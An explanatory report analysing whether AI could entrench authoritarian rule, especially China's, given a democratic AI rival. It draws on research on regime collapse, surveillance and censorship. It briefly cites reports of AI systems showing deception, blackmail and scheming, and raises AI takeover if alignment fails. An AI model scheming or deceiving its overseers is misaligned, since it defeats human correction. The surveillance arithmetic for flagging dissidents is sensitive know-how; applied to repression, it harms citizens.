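# Authoritarian entrenchment in a world with two AI powers

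## What entrenchment means and how authoritarian regimes have ended

Authoritarian entrenchment is when a government that its citizens cannot vote out becomes secure against the revolts, coups, failed successions, economic collapses and foreign defeats that usually bring such governments down. No regime has managed it completely. AI matters here because it might do work for which rulers have always needed people, such as watching the population and using force against it. Of the two countries that lead the world in AI, China is an authoritarian state and the United States, its chief rival, is a democracy. This raises the questions of whether AI could make a regime like China's permanent, and whether a democratic rival with comparable AI would make that more or less likely.

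### The terms

In this report, an authoritarian regime is a government that citizens cannot remove through free and fair elections. Such a regime may still hold elections. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party let other parties compete for decades, but political scientists generally class its rule as authoritarian until at least the mid-1990s. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) gives the common academic definition, a system with limited pluralism, competition or accountable executive authority, but studies authoritarian practices instead because democracies adopt those too. Its six cases include American licence-plate readers, British facial-recognition vans and a Chinese policing platform. This report keeps regimes and practices separate because buying a surveillance system does not by itself make a democracy authoritarian.

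Totalitarianism is the extreme form of authoritarian rule. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, defines it as the complete, enforced subservience of the whole population to the state. The Khmer Rouge, who governed Cambodia for four years and murdered about a quarter of its people, are an example. Mexico's ruling party never came close to that level of control. Stable totalitarianism would be total control that lasts for many generations or forever. It has never occurred, and 80,000 Hours estimates the chance that it will at below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation.

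A regime is entrenched when the usual causes of collapse no longer threaten it, and locked in when it persists indefinitely because nothing left in the world can change it. North Korea is probably the nearest thing to an entrenched regime. One family has ruled it since 1948 and has twice passed power from father to son, though surviving this long doesn't prove that the regime is safe. There are no real examples of lock-in. 80,000 Hours describes a hypothetical one in which an AI system controls a state's army and police and keeps pursuing a dictator's goals long after the dictator has died.

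In a bipolar AI world, two states hold far more advanced AI than anyone else, and neither can dictate to the other. The model is the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union were the two poles.

### The ruler's two problems

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik argues that every dictator faces two separate conflicts. The first, which he calls the problem of authoritarian control, is with the population. The second, which he calls the problem of authoritarian power-sharing, is with the people who help the dictator rule, such as party leaders, generals and traditional elites. This second conflict arises because hardly any ruler has enough resources to govern alone.

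Both problems are hard under dictatorship because no independent authority can enforce a bargain between the ruler and his allies, and because violence is always available as the last means of settling a dispute. An ally who suspects that the ruler is gathering power at his expense can only threaten a rebellion. The threat does not always deter the ruler, since nobody knows whether a rebellion would succeed. A ruler who gets away with several power grabs may end up beyond challenge. Svolik calls this an established autocracy, with Stalin after the purges of the 1930s as an example, and contrasts it with a contested autocracy, in which allies can still credibly threaten the leader. Committees and politburos that meet regularly under known rules help to keep the peace in a contested autocracy, because they let allies see early whether the leader is breaking the bargain.

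Which problem is the more dangerous? Popular accounts picture a crowd in a capital's central square. Svolik counted every authoritarian leader who lost office between 1946 and 2008 by nonconstitutional means, which leaves out natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. He could establish the manner of exit for 303 of them:

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
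|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Stepping down under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls every removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. By his count, insiders have removed far more dictators than popular uprisings have.

The categories overlap more than they appear to in the table. Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu is Svolik's example of a ruler whom the masses overthrew. In December 1989, after nearly a decade of severe shortages, a rally of about 100,000 people called by the government turned against him. He offered higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd. As protests spread across the country, the army refused to go on using force, and within three days he was under arrest. The popular uprising ended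 his rule only once the armed men he relied on had stopped obeying. If machines could do the work of those men, a ruler could control the masses without relying on soldiers to obey, which has not been possible before.

### How long regimes last, and what ends them

Svolik's figures cover leaders, and a regime often survives its leader's fall. Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, and the Soviet system lasted another 27 years. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, therefore coded regimes rather than leaders. They define a regime by the formal and informal rules that determine which group supplies leaders and who influences policy. By this definition, Iran has had two regimes since 1925, the monarchy and the clerical state, with no democracy in between.

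Their data cover 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. The median regime lasted 14 years. Only about 45% of leadership changes brought down the regime, and more than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. So even the fall of the Chinese Communist Party would not guarantee that China became a democracy.

How long an authoritarian regime lasts depends heavily on who holds power. In a military regime, a group of officers decides who rules. In a personalist regime, one individual decides who holds office. In a single-party regime, a party controls careers and policy. *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (Geddes 1999) compared the three types, using regimes that had lasted at least three years and leaving out monarchies and regimes that foreign force had kept in place.

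| | Military | Personalist | Single-party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average life of regimes that had ended by 1998 | 8.8 years | 15.1 years | 22.7 years |
| Share still standing in 1998 | 11% | 16% | 50% |
| Average share that fell in a five-year period | 35% | 20% | 8% |
| Average change in income per head in the year before the fall | +0.4% | −0.5% | about −4% |

The 22.7-year average understates how long single-party regimes last, because it excludes the half that had not yet fallen, which were already 35 years old on average. The 2014 data give a median of 8 years for both military and personalist regimes. Much of the drop for personalist regimes probably comes from using a median, which a few very long dictatorships do not raise as they would an average.

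Geddes explains the ranking with simple games between factions. Most officers care above all about the unity of the army, and their worst outcome is one part of it fighting another. When a military government splits, they can return to barracks with their careers mostly intact. In her illustrative numbers, the majority faction gets 5 from being united in barracks and 4 from being united in power. Party officials have no comparable career to return to. When both factions of a ruling party hold office they get 8 and 10, and when both are out they get nothing. A faction that loses a leadership struggle still gets 3 while its party governs, so a power struggle inside a ruling party usually changes the leader but not the regime.

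The failure rates also allow a rough estimate of what permanence would take. If a regime runs the same risk *p* of falling in every five-year period, its chance of surviving *n* periods is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A single-party regime, at 8%, has a 43% chance of reaching fifty years, and a military regime, at 35%, has about a 1% chance. If technology cut the single-party risk to 1%, the regime would have an 82% chance of lasting a century, which most people would call entrenched, but only about a 13% chance of lasting a thousand years. Lock-in requires the risk to fall almost to zero and stay there. Constant risk is a crude assumption, since in Geddes's data 4% of single-party regimes fell in 1985–1989 and 26% in 1990–1994, the years around the Soviet collapse. A permanent regime would have to survive every such period of high risk.

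Revolts and coups are the visible endings of authoritarian regimes, but they often follow earlier trouble, such as a succession or an economic crisis. Succession is the classic weakness of personal rule. Of the 51 personalist regimes in Geddes's data, only four lasted more than a short time after the dictator's death or ouster, which she suggests is because such rulers eliminate able followers. Ruling parties usually survive a leader's death. Military governments have tended to fall after a year of economic stagnation, while single-party governments have held on until a severe slump. Personalist rulers can survive poor growth but not a disaster so deep that they cannot pay their soldiers and officials.

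Pressure from abroad is harder to count. Foreign armies brought down Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge, yet foreign intervention accounts for just 5% of the exits in Svolik's table. That figure covers only cases in which outsiders removed the leader themselves, and leaves out those in which a foreign shock started a crisis and protesters or a palace faction then removed the leader. The omission matters a good deal for single-party regimes, because Geddes finds that they tend to fall to outside events rather than internal splits.

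China has been a single-party state since 1949 and has outlasted the Soviet Union, which survived for 74 years. It is debatable how well the record of single-party regimes still applies to China. In 2012 Svolik could cite it as a dictatorship with regular, institutionalised changes of leader. But China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018, and Xi Jinping has since begun a third term. This is a step towards personal rule, which has a poor record at succession, although the party organisation beneath Xi remains.

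### How close the world is to two AI powers

The United States leads China in AI by several months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared the two countries using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. In data to December 2025, American developers had built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

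A smaller figure is more widely cited. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, had lagged the best closed models by four months on average since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. Because these estimates compare open models with closed ones, they are only a rough proxy for the gap between China and the United States. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but American companies publish open-weight models too, and Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot, scored about 152 on the index Epoch AI used, against 159 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

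Newer estimates put open-weight models further behind closed ones, though they cover narrower skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October 2026 estimate that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed the best closed models by six to seven months. Another estimate, from September, found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

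According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index declared the performance gap between the two countries "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. When models are improving quickly, a lead of a few percent in score can still amount to several months. But the Index also reports that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, which conflicts with Epoch's finding that American models have led throughout. The two groups presumably count different tests. Either way, the lag is short compared with how long regimes last.

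The gap in computing power looks much greater. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, and that the American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, about eighty times as many, though Epoch calls the Grok 4 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored about as well as Grok 4 roughly six months after Grok 4 came out, so China's large deficit in compute has so far left it months rather than years behind. The debate over rivalry includes whether American export controls on chips can widen that gap.

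The world therefore now has two leading AI powers of unequal strength. No third country is close. Mistral Medium 3, a French model released in May 2025, scored below China's DeepSeek-R1, released four months earlier. Neither power can dictate to the other, but this is at least as much because of nuclear weapons and economic weight as because of AI. Benchmark scores for released models are also weak evidence of what either government can do with AI inside its own borders.

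### Two disputes

The dispute over permanence is about whether AI removes the causes of collapse. 80,000 Hours holds that AI could in principle counter all the forces that have ended totalitarian regimes, which it groups as external competition, internal resistance and succession. Sceptics doubt that a ruler can stop depending on other people, or that machines would serve him more reliably than officers and officials have. The insider removals in Svolik's count matter a great deal here, because better surveillance of the public does not by itself protect a ruler from a colleague in the politburo.

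80,000 Hours describes a regime making itself permanent by using superior AI to dominate its competitors, which by definition it cannot do in a bipolar world. An authoritarian pole would have to make itself permanent while a powerful democracy still stood, and people disagree about whether that rivalry would help or hinder it. Some expect the democracy to preserve the old causes of collapse by outcompeting the regime, pressing it from outside, or just existing as an alternative that the regime's citizens can see. Others expect a threatening rival to give the regime a reason to build up its means of control and its elites a reason to stay loyal.

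## The case that AI could make authoritarian rule permanent

People who think AI could make authoritarian rule permanent start from the ruler's dependence on other people. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, writes that autocracies need humans to carry out their orders, and that humans often have limits to how inhumane they will be. An autocracy that used AI instead would not have that limit. 80,000 Hours makes a similar case. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the most detailed treatment, and examines whether an institution, good or bad, could keep the same goals for millions of years.

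None of them lays the whole argument out as a list, but it needs roughly these premises:

1. Authoritarian regimes fall because of revolts, mutinies, coups, economic failure, failed successions, gradual changes in what the rulers want, or interference from abroad.
2. Apart from foreign interference, these all work through people whom the ruler needs but cannot fully watch or trust, or through the ruler's own death.
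3. Advanced AI could watch those people and eventually do their work, and it would follow the ruler's goals more reliably than they do.
4. AI systems could also store those goals and act on them unchanged after the ruler dies.
5. Some ruler will want to use AI in this way and will get the chance.
6. Nobody outside the regime will be able to stop it.

If all six hold, an authoritarian regime could last indefinitely. History supports the account of how regimes fall, but how much AI can do and whether outsiders could interfere are disputed.

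### What AI would do about each cause of collapse

To revolt, discontented people have to find one another before the police find them. Amodei expects that sufficiently powerful AI could break into almost any computer system, and read and understand the world's electronic communications. A government could then list everyone who disagrees with it, including people who have never said so, and stamp out pockets of disloyalty before they grew. He also worries about propaganda from AI companions that get to know people over years and slowly shape all their opinions. China already uses AI surveillance, notably against the Uyghurs, but Amodei is describing something well beyond what it has today.

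Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme version, in which one AI system as capable as a human watches each person all the time. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight advanced chips, which together did about as much computation as a human brain, or more. At that price, watching China's 1.4 billion people day and night would cost about $120 trillion a year, roughly the world's annual output, and there were only enough chips for a few million such systems. But computing has become 6 to 300 times cheaper per decade. A hundredfold fall would cut the annual cost to about $1.2 trillion, around 6% of China's current output. Finnveden and colleagues think much lighter surveillance would probably be enough, since a dominant regime would mainly have to stop people from acquiring serious weapons or escaping its reach.

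Rulers who depend on soldiers risk mutiny, as Ceaușescu found when his army stopped using force against the crowds. Amodei suggests a ruler could avoid this with a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones controlled by AI, which could defeat a foreign army or follow every citizen around. 80,000 Hours notes that military leaders have sometimes resisted orders they thought tyrannical, which drones would not do. Amodei also worries that in democracies a handful of people might one day operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He adds that most of the weapons now used in Ukraine are not fully autonomous, and it is an open question how far machines can replace soldiers and officials.

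Insiders carried out about two-thirds of the removals in Svolik's count, so coups matter most. Finnveden and colleagues distinguish internal rebellions that the regime's essential supporters launch or allow from those that succeed despite the supporters' resistance. If AI systems did all the essential jobs, there would be no essential supporters left to defect. Any other rebellion would fail as long as the regime was far stronger than the population.

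A ruler could also keep human colleagues and monitor them, perhaps with the advanced lie detection that 80,000 Hours thinks might expose conspirators. This is weaker protection because someone has to run the monitoring, and a security chief who watches the politburo for a dictator has much of what he would need for a coup. The argument therefore requires AI that answers to the ruler alone.

The proponents have the least to offer on economic failure. Amodei imagines an AI adviser, a "virtual Bismarck", whose skills would include economic strategy, but he mainly has in mind a state seeking power over others. Such an adviser would also help only a ruler who took its advice. Finnveden and colleagues expect a society with very advanced AI to be extremely rich, and they point out that a regime whose machines produced its energy and goods could ignore a strike. 80,000 Hours leaves economic failure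 off its list of forces. This is a significant gap for a regime like China's, because Geddes found that single-party governments have tended to hold on until a severe slump.

Succession is the threat to authoritarian rule for which AI offers something quite new. Dictators have long tried to avoid it by living longer. Kim Il-Sung put public money into longevity research and had transfusions of young people's blood, but he still died. 80,000 Hours imagines a dictator leaving his army and police to an AI system, which would not age or die as a human successor would.

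An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, mentioned by Finnveden and colleagues, suggests that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years. The effect appears small because something else usually removes a ruler before he dies. If AI prevented coups and revolts, death would become the main limit on his rule. Even a smooth handover doesn't make a regime safe, because the new leader may want something different. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power through the normal procedures of the Soviet Communist Party, and the Soviet Union dissolved within seven years.

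### How an institution could keep its goals fixed

Finnveden and colleagues examine this problem of drift in detail. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They focus on what AGI would make feasible and say little about whether anyone will do it.

The argument begins with how a regime could record its goals. A written constitution doesn't settle questions its drafters never considered. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the Bible, whose writers nobody can now ask about new technologies. An institution with AGI could store a mind as well as a text. This might be a digital copy of a human brain, if that ever becomes possible, or an AI system that had spent a long time questioning the founders about difficult cases. Officials in 2540 could then consult a mind that the party leadership had stored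 in 2040.

The institution would then have to interpret the record. When a hard case came up, it would start a fresh copy of the stored mind, which had not had a chance to change, and brief it on the facts. The order in which a copy heard the facts might affect its answer, so the institution would start many copies, brief each one differently and compare their judgments. If the copies disagreed, it could choose an option that was clearly not disastrous and avoid the question in future.

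The institution then has to enforce the interpretation. The AI systems that handled daily governing would have to keep learning, which might change their goals. The institution could therefore reset them often to a version it had already tested. Copies that had seen less of the outside world could supervise them, and examiners could test them in simulated crises that the systems could not tell from real ones. Human governments function with officials who have private aims, so Finnveden and colleagues expect the job to be easier with AI systems that share the institution's aims from the start.

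The record must also survive physical damage. Suppose each stored copy of a digit has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted between inspections, and at each inspection a computer restores every copy to the majority value. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two are corrupted between the same two inspections, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. With five copies, it is about 0.001%. Each extra pair of copies cuts the risk by another large factor, so a little extra storage makes errors extremely rare. This works only if the copies fail independently. A fire in a data centre would destroy every copy inside it, so the institution would keep copies in many places around the world. Only a global catastrophe or a deliberate campaign could then destroy them all.

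The last step is to keep outsiders from interfering. Finnveden and colleagues assume an institution that has uncontested military and economic dominance and uses it to stop anyone else from becoming a threat.

Some of this is ordinary computing and some of it is far beyond any present system:

| What the regime needs | Is today's technology enough? |
|---|---|
| Storing the goals, copying them and correcting errors | Yes |
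| Watching the population | Partly. AI surveillance exists, but human-level attention to every person does not |
| Using force without soldiers | Partly. Drones are in wide use, but most still need people |
| Applying the goals faithfully to new situations | No |
| Running the state, the army and the economy without relying on people | No. This needs AGI |

Applying the goals faithfully is the step that most needs better AI, because error correction protects a system's stored data but doesn't affect what the system learns. Even a perfectly preserved AI's goals could change after it read something new. This step also assumes that a regime can build its ideology into a model. Amodei reports that AI systems have shown deception, blackmail and scheming, and he calls training them more an art than a science. He raises this as a danger to humanity in general, but a dictator who gave such a system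 control of his army would face it too.

Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody has solved this problem, which researchers call alignment. They think a regime seeking permanence would need to solve only an easier version of it, because human-level AI would be enough. A dominant regime could spend as much as it liked on checking its systems, even if the checks made them slow and expensive, and it could forbid anyone to build faster ones. If alignment proves impossible, they expect AI systems with their own goals to take charge, so human politics would not continue as before. They consider their claims about preserving information and defending a dominant institution solid, and those about keeping AI loyal less certain. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that AI might make societies stable for billions of years, later listed this idea among the weakest points of his own case in *Weak point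 in "most important century"* (Cold Takes, 2021).

### How likely the proponents think it is

80,000 Hours reaches its estimate of less than 1% by multiplying three guesses about the next century or so. It puts the chance that technology makes entrenchment possible at 25%, the chance that some leader or group tries it at 25%, and the chance that they succeed at 5%. The product is about 0.3%. The 5% is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist.

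The 5% estimate does not fit a bipolar AI world very well, because it covers gaining a decisive advantage over rivals as well as entrenching the regime. 80,000 Hours also describes a case closer to China's, "one country is lost", in which a totalitarian government in one large country uses surveillance and AI to entrench its rule over its own population indefinitely. The government would not have to invent the technology, since it could buy, copy or steal it. 80,000 Hours gives no separate probability for this case, but suggests that control of a single great power may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future.

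Amodei gives no probabilities either, and warns that nothing in his essay is meant to convey likelihood. But he ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he worries about, and writes that an AI-enabled totalitarian state "may even be the default outcome within China". He thinks powerful AI could be one or two years away, and defines it as systems more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that can work unaided for days or weeks. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and has lobbied for the chip export controls that he recommends, which is a reason to treat his ranking with some caution but not to dismiss it.

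The worst outcome is what the philosopher Toby Ord calls an unrecoverable dystopia, "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) lists it as one of three ways humanity could permanently lose its potential, along with extinction and a collapse of civilisation from which it never recovers. He classifies such dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. The EA Forum's entry on dystopia defines an enforced dystopia as one that only some people want, and gives North Korea as an arguable example of a stable local one. Ord's own example, quoted in *One perhaps underrated AI risk*, is a single regime that is "stable from threats internal and external" because it rules everyone on Earth. A permanent dictatorship in one country would be a catastrophe for its people, but it would not by itself meet Ord's definition of an unrecoverable dystopia.

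### Why harder to overthrow does not mean permanent

Much of this argument supports a weaker conclusion than permanence. A regime with a constant 2% chance of falling each year has an expected life of 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 years. If AI cut that risk tenfold, to 0.2%, the regime's expected life would rise to 500 years. For anyone living under it, that would be little different from permanent rule. Yet the regime would more likely than not fall within 350 years, and its chance of lasting ten thousand years would be about two in a billion. At any constant risk above zero, a regime is certain to fall eventually.

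A regime can be permanent only if its yearly risk of falling keeps shrinking. If the risk starts at 0.2% a year and halves every fifty years, the total risk is finite, and the regime has about an 82% chance of never falling. The starting risk is the same as before, so the difference comes entirely from the trend. Finnveden and colleagues expect something like this. An institution could first make itself safe for a few decades, then use that time to develop better methods that extend its expected life to centuries and beyond. Claiming that AI makes a regime permanent therefore means claiming that improvements in control will outpace new threats indefinitely, and evidence that surveillance works well today does little to support that.

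How far AI could lower the risk also depends on where the risk comes from. Suppose, for illustration, that 1.8 points of the original 2% came from inside the country and 0.2 points from abroad. If AI eliminated every internal cause, including coups, revolts and bad successions, the yearly risk would still be 0.2%, and the regime could not reduce it further by controlling its own people more tightly.

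### The premise that a rival breaks

A second AI power contradicts the premise that nobody outside can stop the regime. Finnveden and colleagues explicitly rely on that premise. They claim that AI-based institutions could faithfully pursue their goals "until an external source stops them", and their claim about millions of years also requires a large majority of the world's economic and military powers to agree to set the institution up and give it the power to defend itself. Riedel's own earlier definition, which *What is lock-in* reports, is narrower still because it requires a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top, and a world with two AI powers has no singleton.

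Finnveden and colleagues list foreign intervention among the things that made past states unstable. Other countries can also weaken a regime without invading it. The economist Bryan Caplan, for example, thinks Western prosperity damaged Soviet officials' faith in communism. Finnveden and colleagues argue that outside pressure of either kind wouldn't matter in a highly unified world, such as one under a world government, but that argument doesn't apply to a world with two AI powers.

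The rival also weakens the other steps. A dominant regime can rely on slow, heavily checked AI because it can ban anything faster, but a regime with a rival cannot ban the rival's systems. If careful checking makes its AI less capable, it must either fall behind or trust AI that it has checked less. A rival also undermines the most reliable protection against drift that Finnveden and colleagues describe, which is to halt technological progress so that no unforeseen question ever arises. They mention that Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns during its long isolation, but its government took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A state facing a strong competitor has to keep developing its technology, and so has to accept some of the change that might alter its goals.

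Amodei writes that even if several powers had comparable AI and none could overpower the others, each could still repress its own people, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where three totalitarian superpowers divide the world. The populations would have no powerful AI to defend themselves with. This is a good reply to the view that a rival's mere existence will free a regime's citizens. But it addresses only causes of collapse inside the country, and Amodei concludes that such regimes would be "very difficult to overthrow", which makes them durable but not necessarily permanent. His own recommendations assume that outsiders can affect the outcome. He wants democracies to use AI to help their intelligence services weaken autocracies from within, and thinks that a democratic coalition with a clear lead in AI could limit the autocracies' abuses.

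One way an entrenched regime might still escape interference from a surviving rival is if defence became so much easier than attack that neither power could harm the other at home. Finnveden and colleagues consider this only for alien civilisations, because they assume a single dominant institution that would have no other equals. They conclude that territory nobody can threaten could stay locked in. Two AI powers on one planet would be in a similar position. Nuclear weapons already protect both from invasion, but Amodei doubts that this will last, since powerful AI might find missile submarines or blind the satellites that warn of a launch. Neither nuclear weapons nor drones would keep out ideas or economic pressure, however.

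The other way is a bargain between the two powers. Finnveden and colleagues speculate that states with deep disagreements could jointly design AI systems around a compromise and give those systems the military power to enforce it. The two powers could use such a system to guarantee each other's form of government. The democracy would then help make its rival's rule permanent, and each side would have to trust an AI system that the other had helped build.

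## The case that AI leaves authoritarian rule breakable

Even if no foreign power interfered, AI might not protect a regime from its own people. Some political scientists argue that any system for finding enemies will make politically damaging mistakes, and that repression spoils the information such a system needs. They expect these problems to persist in future models.

### The calibration dilemma

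*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes a trade-off in predicting dissent, which it calls "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". A system that looks for potential dissidents gives each person a risk score, and someone has to choose the score above which the police act. If the threshold is low, the police catch more real opponents but also pursue more innocent people (false positives), who may turn against the regime. Raising it spares some of those people, but the police then miss more real threats (false negatives).

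The dilemma is severe because serious opponents are rare. Suppose a city has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 100 are organising against the government:

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of organisers the system flags | 99% | 70% |
| Share of other adults it flags | 1% | 0.1% |
| Organisers flagged | 99 | 70 |
| Organisers missed | 1 | 30 |
| Innocent people flagged | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
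| Chance that a flagged person is an organiser | about 1% | about 6.5% |

About 99 of every 100 people the first system flags are innocent, even though it sounds very accurate. The second produces a tenth as many false alarms but leaves 30 organisers free, which may be enough to start a movement. In general, if a share *r* of the population are organisers, and a system flags a share *c* of them and a share *f* of everyone else, the chance that a flagged person is an organiser is *rc* ÷ (*rc* + (1 − *r*)*f*). For that chance to reach one half, *f* has to be about as small as *rc*, which in this city means flagging no more than about one in 10,000 innocent people.

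Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at confirming a suspect's identity, but doubt how well it can screen millions of people whom the police have no prior reason to suspect. They expect regimes to switch abruptly between the two, tightening control at sensitive moments and loosening it after a backlash. Their main example is China's sudden retreat from its zero-Covid policy after the protests of late 2022. The example fits their theory only loosely, because zero-Covid restricted almost everybody to stop a virus. The protests show that people resent mass restrictions, but are little evidence of how well AI can pick out dissidents.

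They also write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. The formula will stay the same, but a better model can change the numbers that go into it. Moving the threshold within a given model trades one error for the other, while a better model can reduce both. If a system flagged 95% of the organisers and only one in 100,000 other adults, the police would get 95 organisers and about 10 innocent people. The system would still need a threshold and would still miss five organisers, but the dilemma would be much less severe.

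A regime could get much of this improvement by checking twice. Suppose a second check, as accurate as the low-threshold system, examined only the people flagged by the first. If the two checks made unrelated mistakes, 98 organisers and about 100 innocent people would remain flagged. In practice some mistakes would overlap. For example, both checks would flag a scholar who reads banned websites for work. But AI that could read a suspect's messages would make a second check cheap, and it would relieve human reviewers who would otherwise have too many alarms to handle. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Molly Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, told Truex that more accurate surveillance may provoke less backlash, which would strengthen the surveillance.

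False alarms also create few problems for the state when the response is mild. Spending two hours visiting each of the 10,000 innocent people in the example would take 20,000 hours, or about a year's work for ten officers. Blocking people from buying train tickets takes even less effort. In the same interview, Jennifer Pan, who studies political communication in China, said that Chinese officials will tolerate many false positives to avoid a false negative. She thinks a backlash comes only when a large share of the population suffers, as it did under zero-Covid. A system that bothers 1% of adults might never provoke one.

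The other 99% may not hear about it, or may not care. *Censorship and the Impact of Repression on Dissent* (Pop-Eleches and Way, 2023) uses a panel survey in Moldova to argue that censorship determines whether repression provokes a backlash. Zirui Yang's *Censoring the Small Stuff* argues that when Chinese censors also remove harmless material, people get used to censorship and object to it less. If so, some kinds of false positive could help the regime.

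Better AI can't easily identify people who have not yet decided to protest. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter illustrated the difficulty with a hypothetical crowd of a hundred people in a square. One will riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to the last, who needs ninety-nine. All hundred end up rioting. But if the person who needed one companion needs two instead, the first rioter stays alone. The two crowds are almost identical, so even a system that measured each person's feelings with a tiny error could not reliably predict which crowd would riot.

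A regime might not need to predict unrest, however. If cameras and drones could find the first rioter and remove him within a minute, the other ninety-nine people in the crowd would go home. Fast detection works best against unrest that starts small and spreads. It helps much less when a bank failure or a massacre angers a million people on the same afternoon, because the regime would have to stop all of them at once.

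### What people hide

A ruler who punishes criticism hears mostly praise and cannot tell which of it is sincere. The more his subjects fear him, the less he knows about what they think, and the more reason he has to fear them. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma in his book *The Political Economy of Dictatorship*. Ceaușescu ordered the rally that turned against him, which suggests that he had badly misjudged the public.

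Regimes faced this dilemma before AI and have partial remedies for it. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell 2023) mentions secret opinion polls that only officials may read, and petition systems that let people complain without addressing one another. Officials can use both to learn what the public thinks without revealing it to the public.

Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that more repression makes AI worse at recognising dissent. Yang reasons that people under repression censor themselves, so their posts contain less of the information an AI system would need.

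Yang tested this on censorship. By Farrell's account, Yang took 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and scored their political sensitivity with a model that a Chinese social-media company used. He found that AI became less accurate at censorship as earlier repression increased, and that the drop was larger during political crises, when people began to say things they had previously kept to themselves. Adding more Weibo posts hardly helped, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, where the Chinese government could not censor them, helped a good deal.

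The 2022 protests in China illustrate why AI censorship is so difficult in a crisis. Law (2026) writes in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that "AI cannot censor ideas it has never read". Demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper, which had meant nothing in particular before, so a model trained on earlier posts would not have learned to flag a photograph of one.

In a world with two AI powers, the Twitter result implies that a free rival helps the regime censor its own people, because an open society produces the frank discussion that a censor's model lacks. Yang and Roberts (2023) make the same general point about data from democracies in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*. A regime that silenced the whole world would lose this source. Law, a former Hong Kong legislator and democracy activist, thinks foreign data only partly fills the gap, because people inside China use puns and coded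 phrases that rarely appear abroad. He advises Chinese dissidents on foreign platforms to write plainly, so that the censors have fewer coded phrases to learn from.

Yang's finding may not fully carry over to much stronger models, because he tested a system that learns to recognise sensitive posts from examples. A large language model already has broad knowledge of politics and language, and it may work out what a new euphemism means from context or a one-sentence instruction. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) quotes Xiao Qiang, a researcher of Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, who expects such a model to greatly improve the efficiency and precision of information control. Yang is unpersuaded, and writes in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that changes to algorithms, computing power or the amount of data are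 not enough to solve the problem.

Xiao probably has the stronger argument on censorship, because censors only have to catch up quickly. In September 2025 a live microphone picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Law reports that posts about "150 years old" surged on Chinese platforms before censors suppressed them, and that one user's private joke about immortality never reached his colleague on the messaging app WeChat. Better models should shorten the delay before censors act, though a crisis could still move too fast for them.

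A censorship system can also be useful even if it misjudges some posts. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, examined a commercial system from a leading Chinese internet company and found that its decisions differed notably from those of human censors. They concluded that its main strength was profiling users and sorting information on a large scale.

Private conversations with chatbots might also show a government what people would never post. People lose little by keeping quiet about politics in public, but when they ask a chatbot for help with a debt, an illness or a corrupt local official, they have to describe the problem fairly honestly to get a useful answer. A government that read millions of these conversations could find out which towns were angry, and about what, without a survey.

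This is still a conjecture, and users would adapt once they knew that officials were reading their chats. Censorship would also teach them to be careful. When Pan was using the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to plan a trip to the Great Wall, the conversation touched on Mao Zedong and the whole chat disappeared, including the ticket times. After a few experiences like that, a user would probably stop mentioning politics but keep asking about debts and illnesses. Chatbots therefore seem likely to reveal grievances more reliably than plans to act on them. For a ruler who wants to defuse anger before it spreads, that would still greatly ease the dictator's dilemma that Wintrobe described.

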